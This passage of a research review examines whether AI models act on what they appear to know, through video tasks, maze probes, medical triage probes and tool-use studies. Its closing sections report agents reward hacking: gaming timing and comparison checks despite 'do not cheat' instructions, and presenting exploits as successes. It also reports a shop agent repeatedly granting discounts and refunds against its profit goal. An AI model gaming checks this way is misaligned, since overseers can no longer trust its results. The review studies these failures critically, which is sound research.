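The gain from the notes shows that models can use causal facts when they have them in writing. The video, the log and the options stayed the same, so the notes must account for the improvement. The models still had to work out what a consequence, such as an apple on the ground, meant for their choice. The notes added 18.5 points when a mishap or its repair called for a change of plan, compared with 8.1 points when the right choice was to continue with the plan.

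The same result weakens the case for a knowing-doing gap in the video-only version. A model can identify the moment when an arm hits an apple without detecting where the apple went, so it would get the cause question right but lack the fact it needed to choose an action. This probably explains some of the 32.3% of pairs in which only the cause answer was right.

The notes may also have helped by directing attention to the few log entries that mattered. Li and colleagues tested for this using decisions with explicit rules. Adding the relevant facts to the record of events raised the accuracy of JEV, one of their fast systems, from 79% to 97%, while adding the same number of irrelevant facts lowered it to 75%. Adding notes about unimportant events would test for this in the household videos.

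Even with the log and the notes, the six models chose wrongly about half the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose correctly 72.8% of the time, but Qwen3.5 122B, a larger and older Alibaba model, improved only from 33.1% with the log alone to 37.1% with both, which could be chance. Errors made with both are better candidates for a knowing-doing gap because the prompt contained the relevant consequence. Confirming the gap would also require asking the models what the notes implied about the state of the room.

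### Asking the model to consider what has changed

Cai and colleagues also tried a prompt that added no facts. Before choosing an action, the model had to state in at most two sentences whether anything had disrupted the task and whether its effects still mattered. The prompt included a warning not to assume a disruption had occurred.

Gemini 3.8 Flash improved from 47.0% to 55.0% on the 151 paired action questions. In the fruit plate question, it wrote that another person had taken grapes and left fewer than 12, and then chose to add more. Qwen3.8 Flash rose from 31.1% to 34.4%, and Qwen3.8 27B fell from 31.8% to 27.8%. Neither Qwen change was statistically significant.

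The result for Gemini 3.8 Flash is only modest evidence that the prompt helps. The prompt corrected 21 of its answers and made nine correct ones wrong, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. With three models tested, one such result is not very surprising. The model also scored 49.7% on the same questions in an earlier run with the ordinary prompt, so its score varies by a few points even when the prompt stays the same.

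However, the pattern of improvement is what we would expect if the model had failed to use something it knew. The table splits the questions by whether Gemini 3.8 Flash had answered the paired cause question correctly. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| Cause answer | Questions | Action right, answering directly | Action right, after the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 108 | 43.5% | 56.5% |
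| wrong | 43 | 55.8% | 51.2% |

When the model answered directly, it did worse at choosing actions on tasks where it had the cause right than on tasks where it had the cause wrong, though a difference of this size could be chance. When it wrote the assessment, it did better on the tasks where it had the cause right. On those tasks, 19 answers improved and five got worse, compared with two that improved and four that got worse on the others.

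The prompt added no information about the video, so the corrected answers must have come from something the model could already extract from the video. Whether the model knew the effects before writing them down depends partly on what counts as knowing, since it may have worked them out only when asked. Either way, it had not used them to choose an action.

The gain was also much smaller than the one from the written notes, which raised the same model's accuracy by 19.9 points over the log alone. Gemini 3.8 Flash seems to have missed some consequences in the video and failed to use others. Cai and colleagues suggest that weaker models may misjudge what has changed and then choose wrongly with more confidence, but they call this speculative.

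### How much the named action could explain

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the cause question reveals the right action. A model told that the next action is to add grapes can look for a clip in which something happens to grapes, without understanding that there are now too few. The researchers therefore describe their result as a mismatch in behaviour, and don't claim that the models recalled the right cause and ignored it.

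The models chose the wrong action in 66% of pairs. In about half of those, or 32% of all pairs, they identified the right cause. By the same simplification as before, they would have identified it without guessing in about 32% of the wrong-action pairs, or 21% of all pairs. This rough correction for guessing reduces the possible gap from 32% of all pairs to 21%. If the models found all of these causes by matching the named action to a clip, there would be no evidence of a gap.

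Another shortcut may have made some cause questions easier. A second person appearing in a clip is easy to notice, so a model could choose that clip without understanding what the person had changed. Fifteen of the 16 models did better on cause questions when another person had interfered than when whoever was doing the task had caused the mishap. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 88% in the first case and 60% in the second. The models' average scores on action choices hardly differed between the two kinds of task.

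The results of the assessment prompt suggest that correct answers to the cause question don't come entirely from matching the action to a clip. The prompt didn't name the right action, yet it helped Gemini 3.8 Flash only where the model had answered the cause question correctly. If matching fully explained those correct answers, we would have little reason to expect this pattern. The evidence covers one model and a few changed answers.

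The household video study and Li and colleagues' study both tested Qwen3.8 27B with its reasoning turned off. In the household videos, its action accuracy was about two points lower when it identified the right cause than when it didn't. In Li and colleagues' study, it acted correctly in 81% of cases when it had every fact right and 70% when it didn't. Unlike Li and colleagues' fact questions, the household cause question names the right action, which may have made it a worse measure of the model's causal knowledge. But Li and colleagues used written records and asked mostly about the current situation, so the difference could also come from the task.

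A better question would leave out the action and ask about the consequence, such as whether the plate still has 12 grapes. If a model answered this correctly and then carried the plate to the living room, it would show a knowing-doing gap much more clearly.

### Choosing an answer and carrying out an action

The "actions" in these household tasks are multiple-choice answers about recordings. The models were given the options, and a wrong choice changed nothing in the video. As *SCOPER* (2026) points out, tests on recorded observations can't show whether an agent would look for missing evidence, revise its plan or recover from its own failures.

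*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) let agents experiment on simulated systems such as greenhouses and data centres. In one part, the agents gathered data and then answered specified causal questions. In another, a system's output had dropped, and the agents could run 15 experiments on about 25 controls before they had to recommend a fix and explain the fault.

Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96% of the basic questions right but succeeded in fewer than 4% of the repairs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 12 models on repairs, succeeded in 43%. The basic questions specify which effect to examine, while an agent repairing a system has to find out which of its many controls matter. Because the two parts require different knowledge, the large difference in scores is not clear evidence of a gap between knowing and doing.

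Chen and colleagues traced the agents' experiments to see where the repairs failed. Some models rarely tested a control that could fix the fault. The strongest models tested the right controls but often missed the right setting or combination. When an agent tried a fix that worked, it almost always recommended that fix. Like the bandit players, these agents failed mostly because they didn't find the effects they needed.

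Robots must also turn a decision into movement. In *STAGE*, Jin, Liang and Shen (2026) kept a scene fixed and changed only the object named in the instruction. The intended object was recoverable in every case, but the movements of OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot directly, scored only 6.8% on a measure of how much they responded to the change. This experiment concerns knowledge of an instruction rather than of an action's effects, but a multiple-choice test would not detect this kind of failure.

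## Information inside a model that its output does not follow

Like the robot experiment, two studies from 2026 look for information that a model has but doesn't act on, one in a maze and one in medical messages. Both use probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's activations. Unlike a questionnaire or a rationale, a probe can find information that the model never writes down. But a probe's results are hard to compare with the model's actions because the two are measured in different units.

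### Reading beliefs and values in a maze

Okcu and colleagues analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs of gpt-oss-20b in a maze based on the grids of Arghal and colleagues. The maze has 142 possible states, each combining the agent's position with whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. At each step the model saw the whole map and whether it had the key, but not its earlier moves.

The researchers wanted to know whether each move made sense given what the agent believed and valued. They estimated its belief with three probes, for position, key and door, and multiplied the probes' probabilities to get one for every state. If the position probe gives a cell 0.5, the key probe gives "no key" 0.9 and the door probe gives "locked" 1.0, that combination gets 0.45. They then rescaled the results so that the possible states added up to 1. They did this twice for each decision, once with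 activations from just before the reasoning and once with activations from its end.

They estimated the agent's values by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backward from an agent's choices to the values that would explain them. Each state s gets a value g(s), and a move is worth as much as the state it leads to. The method assumes that better moves are more likely:

P(a) = exp(g(sₐ)) / Σ exp(g(s_b)), summed over all four moves b

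Here sₐ is the state that follows move a. If one move leads to a state worth 1 and the other three lead to states worth 0, the formula gives the first move a probability of 48%. If that state is worth 3 instead, the probability is 87%. The researchers defined each state's value as a weighted sum of the model's average activations in that state, and chose the weights that made the model's actual moves as probable as possible.

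### The belief-action gap

An agent that isn't sure where it is can lose value in two ways. It may choose badly given what it believes, or it may choose sensibly and still be wrong about the state. Okcu and colleagues separate the two. Write Q(s, a) for the value of the state that follows move a from state s, and E for the average over states, weighted by the agent's estimated belief. If the agent chooses a, then

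R = max E[Q(s, b)] − E[Q(s, a)], with the maximum over moves b

I = E[max Q(s, b)] − max E[Q(s, b)]

R is the belief-action gap, the expected value the agent loses by taking its chosen action instead of the best action given its estimated belief. I is the value of perfect information, or how much the agent could gain by learning the true state before choosing. R and I add up to the total expected regret.

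Suppose the belief gives state 1 a probability of 0.8 and state 2 a probability of 0.2. In each state, a different move is correct and worth 1, and all other moves are worth 0.

| Move | Value in state 1 | Value in state 2 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

The best single move earns 0.8 on average and going right earns 0.2, so R is 0.6 if the agent goes right. An agent that knew the state would always earn 1, which is 0.2 more than the best single move, so I is 0.2. The total regret is 0.8.

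R doesn't depend on whether the move succeeds. If the agent is really in state 2, going right succeeds, but R is still 0.6 because the move went against the belief. Going up would fail there, but R would be zero.

The formula also takes the effect of each move from the maze program, so using it means assuming that the agent has perfect causal knowledge. An agent that knew where it was but misjudged where a move would lead could have a large R without ignoring anything it knew. This matters little in a maze but would matter in a task like managing stock.

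### A smaller gap after reasoning

The researchers got the "before" figures by making the model name a move without reasoning. The table compares these moves with the ones it made after reasoning. "New states" are states that were not in the probes' training data.

| Quantity | All decisions, before | All decisions, after | New states, before | New states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap (R) | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
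| Value of perfect information (I) | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| R as a share of regret | 69% | 46% | 45% | 30% |

R fell by 43% across all decisions, while the decoded belief became less certain. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make a model's actions fit its beliefs about the state better without making those beliefs more precise. This is plausible because reasoning also improves actions in other tasks, but the measurement has several weaknesses.

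First, a less certain belief can lower R by itself. In the example above, suppose the probe gives the two states 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. The agent still goes right and its values are the same, but R falls by two thirds to 0.2, and I is now 0.4. In the real results, too, R is down, I is up and the probe is less certain.

The probe's uncertainty is also weak evidence of what the model had lost track of. In new states, the position probe identified the exact cell in 34.8% of cases before reasoning and 13.1% after, although the map shows the agent's position throughout. It did much better in states it had trained on. All three probes were right both before and after reasoning in 2,465 decisions. Given the 13.1% accuracy, at most about 100 of those can have come from the 762 decisions in new states. The position probe therefore seems to have largely memorised its training states, so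 the new-state columns are the better test.

The values are also a problem, because the researchers fitted them separately before and after reasoning, and inverse reinforcement learning has no natural unit of value. The formula gives larger differences in value to an agent that follows the same preferences more consistently, and these can make R larger. The two figures, 0.467 and 0.268, may therefore be on different scales. The share of regret in the last row avoids this problem and also falls, but it would fall in the example with the less certain belief too (from 75% to 33%). Scoring both moves against one belief and one set of values would deal with both problems.

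A more basic problem is that the estimated values don't explain the moves very well. In states left out of the fitting, they predicted 29.2% of the moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. If these values aren't the agent's, a move that conflicts with them isn't evidence that the agent acted against its own values. R may have been higher before reasoning simply because the values fitted those moves worse.

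The model also seems to have been biased toward answering "right". When forced to answer with no reasoning, it gave that move an average probability of 0.66 in decisions where it eventually moved right. In decisions where it eventually moved up or down, it gave the move it later made an average probability of only 0.14. Such a bias would be a real failure to use the map, but values attached to places can't describe it properly.

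Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that, in general, behaviour alone cannot separate what an agent values from how poorly it pursues those values. Any policy looks perfectly rational if we assume the agent values exactly the actions it takes. In the maze, an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is, so a flexible enough method could infer that it values staying there. R stays above zero partly because Okcu and colleagues allowed only simple value functions, and more flexible ones would probably lower R even if the agent stayed the same.

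As a control, the researchers fitted the values to the moves of a planner that always takes a shortest route. In a separate test on a four-room grid, this method predicted 96.0% of the planner's moves but only 45.4% of the model's. They take this as a sign that the activations support a better ordering of moves than the model's behaviour shows. Part of the difference may instead arise because the planner follows a fixed rule while the model's moves involve some randomness, which would make the planner's moves easier to predict from any good description of the state.

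### Choices that settle halfway through the reasoning

Okcu and colleagues also looked at when the model settled on a move. For each of 1,276 decisions, they cut the reasoning off at up to 80 places, made the model name a move, and recorded the probability of each option. They defined the commitment point as the point after which the preferred move never changed. The preference changed six times on average before that point, and the median commitment point came 49% of the way through the reasoning.

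The text contained a clear conclusion in 753 decisions, and in all but one of these the preference settled before the conclusion. That order is almost guaranteed, because a model seldom changes its preference after writing its conclusion. The size of the gap, a median of 523 tokens, is more informative. After the commitment point, the share of sentences spent reading the map fell from 68% to 29% and the share spent working on a solution rose from 25% to 45%, so the later text wasn't just repetition.

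For 46 decisions, the researchers asked after each sentence of the reasoning whether each of the four neighbouring cells was a wall, whether the agent had the key, and whether the door was open. Of 682 changes in the preferred move, only 14 came with a change in whether any of these six answers was right, which suggests that most of the changes did not come from correcting mistakes about the maze. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, the model had all six answers right.

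The six questions don't cover the route, and the model may have lost track of it. That would be missing knowledge, although it looks like knowledge that doesn't guide action. A model can know which neighbouring cells are open without knowing which of them leads to the key in the fewest steps. By Li and colleagues' test, correct answers to the six questions would usually leave more than one move possible.

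The three decisions in which the model walked into a wall it could correctly report don't have this problem, because walking into a wall never helps. The researchers asked the model about these walls while showing it different amounts of its original reasoning, but not the final move. The correct reports aren't surprising, since the model answered 94% of the wall questions correctly on a larger set of 33 states. These decisions are still the study's clearest examples of a knowing-doing gap, and identifying them requires neither probes nor estimated values.

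### Editing the reasoning and editing the activations

To test what controls the move, Okcu and colleagues combined the map from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, which had ended in a different move. On average, the model gave the move from the inserted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it had originally made on that map 0.13 to 0.17. Telling the model to disregard the inserted reasoning changed its choice in only 5.8% of cases.

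The researchers added a single sentence claiming that, on a second look at the map, the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that choice every time if the probability of the move it would otherwise have made was still below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was already 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

The written reasoning therefore strongly influences the move, sometimes more than the map does. This suggests how a model could report a wall correctly and still walk into it. It uses the map to answer a direct question, but bases its move on earlier reasoning that may contain a mistake. Similarly, in the bandit test, Gemma 2 27B pressed the button it had wrongly named as the best in its rationale.

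Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers edited those at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a probe could predict how settled the model's decision was (a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a prediction from length). Pushing these activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as pushing them in a random direction. Replacing them completely with activations from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

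Okcu and colleagues conclude that information can be easy to read at a place where changing it gives little control. The comparison isn't exact, because the probe measured how decided the model was, while the edits were meant to change which move it chose. The edits also left the earlier reasoning intact, so the model could still use it. The researchers say their results don't show that the model ignores the information.

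### Medical messages that a probe sorts better than the model

The second study concerns triage, or sorting patients by how urgently they need care. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 patient messages and notes to Qwen 2.5 7B. Doctors had judged that 144 described a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and that 256 were harmless. The researchers asked the model whether each one contained a hazard and what to do about it, then used a program to search the replies for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

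By this count, the model caught 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45.1%, and correctly left 84.4% of the harmless messages unflagged. A probe trained on the model's activations distinguished hazardous from harmless messages far better, with an AUROC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues subtract 45.1 from 98.2 and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen hazardous message a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50%. Unlike AUROC, sensitivity depends on the score threshold chosen for raising an alarm.

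Suppose a nurse rates three hazardous messages 6, 7 and 8 out of ten and three harmless ones 1, 2 and 3. The ratings have an AUROC of 100%, because every hazardous message outranks every harmless one. If the nurse raises the alarm only at 8 or above, the sensitivity is 33%. Subtracting the sensitivity from the AUROC would give a gap of 67 points, although the nurse acted on every rating and only set the threshold too high. A nurse who raised the alarm for every message would have a sensitivity of 100% even if they could not tell hazardous messages from harmless ones.

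In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. An internal probe distinguished the conclusions that followed from those that did not with an AUROC of 96.4%. Ranking the conclusions by how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no" gave an AUROC of 88.7% without a probe, because the model favoured "yes" generally less strongly for conclusions that did not follow.

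Changing one number, the threshold between yes and no, raised the accuracy to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect, and longer reasoning raised its accuracy to 90%. Most of what looked like hidden knowledge was therefore present in the model's output probabilities, but the threshold was badly placed. The probe's advantage over the output probabilities was even smaller in larger versions of the model. With 8 billion parameters, its AUROC was less than one percentage point higher.

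For Qwen 2.5 7B, a fairer comparison uses the same measure for the model's replies and the probe. The published counts give the replies an accuracy of 70%, compared with 96% for the probe. The AUROC of a yes-or-no answer is the average of its sensitivity and the share of harmless messages it leaves unflagged, which is 65% here. The difference is still 26 points in accuracy and 33 in AUROC, so the subtraction exaggerates a real difference. Some of the remaining difference may come from the model's threshold for flagging a message. Asking for a one-word answer and ranking the messages by the probability of "yes" would show how much.

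### Whether the replies and the probe measure the same thing

The keyword search missed many good replies. The prompt said that the model was helping a care coordinator, so the model often wrote that someone should contact the patient's healthcare provider, wording that wasn't on the keyword list. With a better search, sensitivity rose from 45.1% to 72.9%, and the reported gap fell from 53 points to 25. The original list also suits some of the 144 hazards badly. Twenty-one are privacy problems, for which "call 911" or "call your doctor" isn't an obvious answer.

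*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found a similar effect in six frontier models. On four cases, the models were scored as recommending too little urgency 17% of the time with the original answer format and 50% of the time when they answered freely. Every free answer scored as a failure had recommended same-day care, which the scoring placed in a less urgent category.

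The probe may have relied partly on signs of who wrote each message rather than on its medical content. Half of the messages were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and a doctor wrote the other half for research. The doctor's half contained 132 of the 144 hazards, while the patients' half contained 188 of the 256 harmless messages. A classifier that detected only who wrote each message, and labelled all of the doctor's messages hazardous and all of the patients' messages harmless, would have an accuracy of 80% and an AUROC of 83%.

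The results from different layers add to this doubt. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and information that takes work to compute should appear only in the later ones. The probe already had an AUROC of 96.4% at the first of the 28 layers, compared with 98.2% at the best. Since the researchers averaged the activations over the whole text, the probe at the first layer could probably do well just from which words appeared. By contrast, the AUROC of Villuri and colleagues' probe was at most 60% up to layer 4 and reached about 95% by layer 16, which suggests that the model had to compute what the probe detected.

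Testing the probe separately on the real and the invented messages would show how much it relied on their source. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses a stricter design that would also work here. Its probe is given pairs of texts that are identical except for one inserted error, so it can't use differences in style or difficulty. A medical version could change only the dose of a drug.

### Attempts to correct the missed hazards

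If the model contains the information but fails to act on it, strengthening the information should improve its replies. Basu and colleagues tested four ways of doing this, one on Steerling-8B and three on Qwen 2.5 7B. Steerling-8B passes its computations through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can turn up or down.

| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
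| Hazard concepts turned off (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts turned off (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Hazard features set to a high level | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Push toward "caught", layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Push toward "caught", layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random push, layer 23 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Changing the concepts in Steerling-8B did more harm than good, and changing random concepts had about the same effect. The third method used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features. The researchers found 3,695 features associated with hazards and raised the top 20, but no result changed. They suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. Changing random features had no effect either, so the edit may have been too weak.

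The two pushes are nearly the same method at neighbouring layers. The researchers averaged the activations for hazards the model had caught, subtracted the average for those it had missed, and added the difference to the model's activations as it wrote its reply. The table shows the strongest push they tried at each layer. At layer 23 this corrected 24% of the missed hazards, but a push a tenth as strong corrected five misses and made the model miss five hazards it had caught. The random push in the table was half as strong as the best one because the researchers ran out of computing time.

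Even the best result may not mean that the model made better use of what it knew. The table covers only hazardous messages, and a push that made the model raise more alarms on hazardous and harmless messages alike would also correct missed hazards. Counting the new false alarms among the 256 harmless messages would show whether this happened. The researchers also calculated the pushes from the same hazards they tested them on, which can make a method look better than it is.

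Basu and colleagues conclude that understanding what a model represents does not yet give people a reliable way to correct it. Their results support this for the methods they tried, but are weaker evidence that the model had knowledge of the hazards it missed, because steering would also fail if the probe had picked up something the model doesn't use.

### What decodable information shows about knowledge

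Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe is trained separately from the model, so a successful probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this as a limitation of probing.

A probe can even reach high accuracy by learning the task itself rather than reading the answer from the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes training a second probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can learn only by memorising. Selectivity is the first probe's accuracy minus the second's. If the probes score 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, selectivity is only five points, so the first probe's high accuracy reveals little about the model. A control task would have been a useful check on the position probe in the maze.

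It is also important to compare a probe's accuracy with what can be predicted from the text itself. *Before the Choice* (2026) tested whether a model represents an option it didn't choose. The probe's accuracy was 2.0%, while a simple method that saw only seven features of the text and the model's choice got 19.5%. A probe that scored 19.5% on this test might have looked impressive compared with chance without finding anything beyond what was in the prompt.

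The same question arises for tool use. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, counted a model as needing a calculator for a sum if it failed at least once in ten attempts without one. Four models called the calculator when they didn't need it, or skipped it when they did, in 26.5% to 54.0% of cases. Probes could often detect the need from the models' activations, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that most of the mismatch arises between recognising the need and acting on it. But the sums ranged from simple additions to long multiplications, so a probe could do well by detecting how hard the sum looked, even if the model didn't recognise that it would fail. Some of the mismatches were harmless, such as the 38% of cases in which Qwen3-8B used a calculator for a sum it could do alone.

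To learn whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B. They split the activations into features and ranked them twice, by their weight in the probe and by their influence on the model's true-or-false answers. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing 16 of these shared features changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The shared features' larger effect is unsurprising, since the researchers chose them partly for their influence on the answers. The low figure for the probe-only features is more informative, because it means that much of the information the probe used had little effect on the model's answers.

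A model's output can also depend on activations from which probes can read little. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found such places in image models that count objects, where editing the activations changed the count. The maze probes' worse performance after reasoning therefore doesn't show that gpt-oss-20b had less information about its position.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for treating something inside a model as a belief. It should be accurate where the model ought to know the answer. It should be coherent, so that a statement and its negation aren't both represented as true. It should work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. Each condition is a matter of degree. Accuracy alone can mislead. One earlier set of truth probes scored over 80% on simple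 facts but only 40% to 60% once the researchers added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

Neither study's probes come close to meeting all four conditions. In the maze, the probes decoded the key and the door well but the position poorly in new states, and nobody edited those particular beliefs to see whether the moves changed. In the medical study, the probe was accurate on a set of messages from mixed sources but might not be accurate within each source, and the attempts to steer the model give only weak evidence that it uses the information the probe detects.

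The best evidence that a probe can find knowledge missing from a model's answers comes from a smaller-scale test. Villuri and colleagues looked at the 82 conclusions, 7% of the total, that a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters had judged wrongly. A probe trained on other kinds of argument got 63% of them right. The model's activations therefore contained some information about the correct answer that its reply didn't reflect, but only for some of these errors.

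## Agents that criticise an action and take it anyway

Researchers can see a knowing-doing gap without a probe when an agent writes down the case against an action and then takes that action. Two records published in June 2025, one from a real shop and the other from programming tests, have become well-known examples of agents acting against what they seem to know. Neither was designed to measure a knowing-doing gap, so the reasons for the behaviour are harder to establish than the behaviour itself.

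### A discount for nearly every customer

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month and described the results in *Project Vend*. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, which the staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages, while people from the evaluation company Andon Labs did the physical work. Its instructions were to make a profit.

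Customers talked Claudius into giving out many discount codes, and it also offered Anthropic employees 25% off. One employee questioned the employee discount because 99% of the customers were Anthropic employees, which made it a price cut for nearly everyone. If a drink costs the shop $2 and sells for $3 (invented numbers), taking 25% off reduces the profit from $1 to 25 cents, and the shop has to sell four times as many drinks to make the same profit.

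Claudius called this "an excellent point" and agreed that its customers were mostly Anthropic employees. After more discussion, it announced that it would simplify its prices and eliminate discount codes, but it was offering the codes again within days.

In the part of its reply that Anthropic quotes, Claudius concedes the fact about its customers but doesn't mention lost profit. Its plan to eliminate the codes is better evidence that it had drawn the right conclusion, but this is still uncertain, because an agent that tends to agree with people might announce such a plan just because the employee seemed to want one.

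### Forgetting, pleasing the customer, or neither

There are at least three explanations for what Claudius did. It may have lacked the relevant knowledge when it offered the codes, even if it had stated that knowledge days earlier. It may have had a goal other than profit, such as pleasing the person asking. Or its choice may not have followed from any goal, as with a habit.

The shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, so Claudius had to keep notes, and Anthropic lists memory among the main difficulties. Anthropic doesn't report whether the notes included Claudius's decision about the codes. If they didn't, Claudius may have had no record of the decision when the next customer asked for a code, which would be a failure of memory rather than a failure to act on knowledge. Some of the shop's other losses clearly involved missing knowledge, as when Claudius quoted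 prices for metal cubes without doing any research and sold them for less than they cost.

Anthropic guesses that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. This fits the discounts, which went to people who asked for them, but it fits some of the other mistakes poorly. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only replied that it would keep the request in mind. Accepting would have pleased the customer and made a large profit, although Claudius may not have known what Irn-Bru cost. Another customer pointed out that the shop was selling Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where employees could take it for free. Claudius kept selling it anyway, which helped neither the shop's profit nor its customers.

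Armstrong and Mindermann's point about inferring aims from behaviour also applies to Project Vend. Unlike the maze study, Project Vend has only the agent's messages and sales, with no separate estimate of its beliefs or values.

### Fewer discounts and more refunds

By December 2025 the shop had largely stopped having loss-making weeks, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025). By then Anthropic had replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, rewritten the instructions, and given Claudius a web browser and a customer-tracking system. Claudius could also now see what it had paid for each item, information it had previously lacked.

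Anthropic considers forced procedures among the most effective changes. In the prompt, it instructed Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a customer's request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. The change resembles the forced first round in the bandit games.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model. Cash told Claudius that every financial decision needed approval and that nothing should sell at a margin below 50%. It then approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the whole price instead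 of part of it.

The extra refunds are the best evidence in the record that the agents were trying to please people, because a general readiness to say yes would produce them and forgetting a decision about discount codes would not. Some of the refunds may have been justified, though, and a busier shop will have more of them. Anthropic also improved the prompts and the staff grew tired of asking for deals, so the fall in discounts doesn't show that the newer models were better at acting on what they knew.

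### Instructions that barely reduced cheating

Reward hacking means raising the score on a task in a way that defeats the task's purpose. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once somebody optimises for it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described many cases in its June 2025 report, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*.

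In one of METR's tasks, the agent had to speed up a program that trains a model while leaving the resulting model essentially unchanged. The scoring software timed the program and compared the resulting model with a reference. An agent could satisfy both checks without doing the training. METR saw cheating in almost 100% of attempts at this task, according to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, an attempt to repeat the finding.

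METR also tried several wordings of the instructions. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reprints the rates.

| Wording | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because researchers will use the result in work on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

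All five rates are multiples of 5%, which would fit about 20 attempts per wording. With so few attempts, the differences from the original wording could easily be chance. The safer conclusion is that none of the wordings came close to stopping the behaviour.

If the agents had cheated because they didn't know the user objected, telling them should have helped. With the last wording, they had also been told that other people would build on the result, so a fake one would do harm. They may still not have recognised their own method as cheating, much as the NetHack agents may not have recognised the fatal staircase.

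*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* separately compared five models across four scenarios. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to.

### What agents write before and after cheating

*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks that agents could also solve honestly. Two automated judges agreed that the agent had cheated in 681 runs, and another model then classified what the agent had written in those runs. The counts below were calculated from the published totals.

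| What the agent wrote | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned whether the method was valid | 113 | 17% |
| Identified the shortcut and presented it as a success | 291 | 43% |
| Discussed only whether the result would hold on new data | 225 | 33% |
| Nothing relevant, or no usable text | 52 | 8% |

*BAITBENCH* combines the top two rows and reports that 59% of the agents identified the shortcut or questioned its validity. Only the 17% in the top row criticised the method and used it anyway. The agents in the second row knew what their action would do but may have regarded it as a clever solution. Rogero quotes a similar finding from another test, in which 72% of the cheating episodes included an explicit justification, often that the exploit was ordinary problem-solving.

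These figures cover only runs in which the agent cheated. To tell whether criticism makes any difference, we would also need to know how often agents questioned a shortcut and then didn't take it. If they did so in 1,000 other runs, the 113 would be rare exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 5.6 percentage points less often with a "validity-aware" prompt, a difference small enough that it could be chance.

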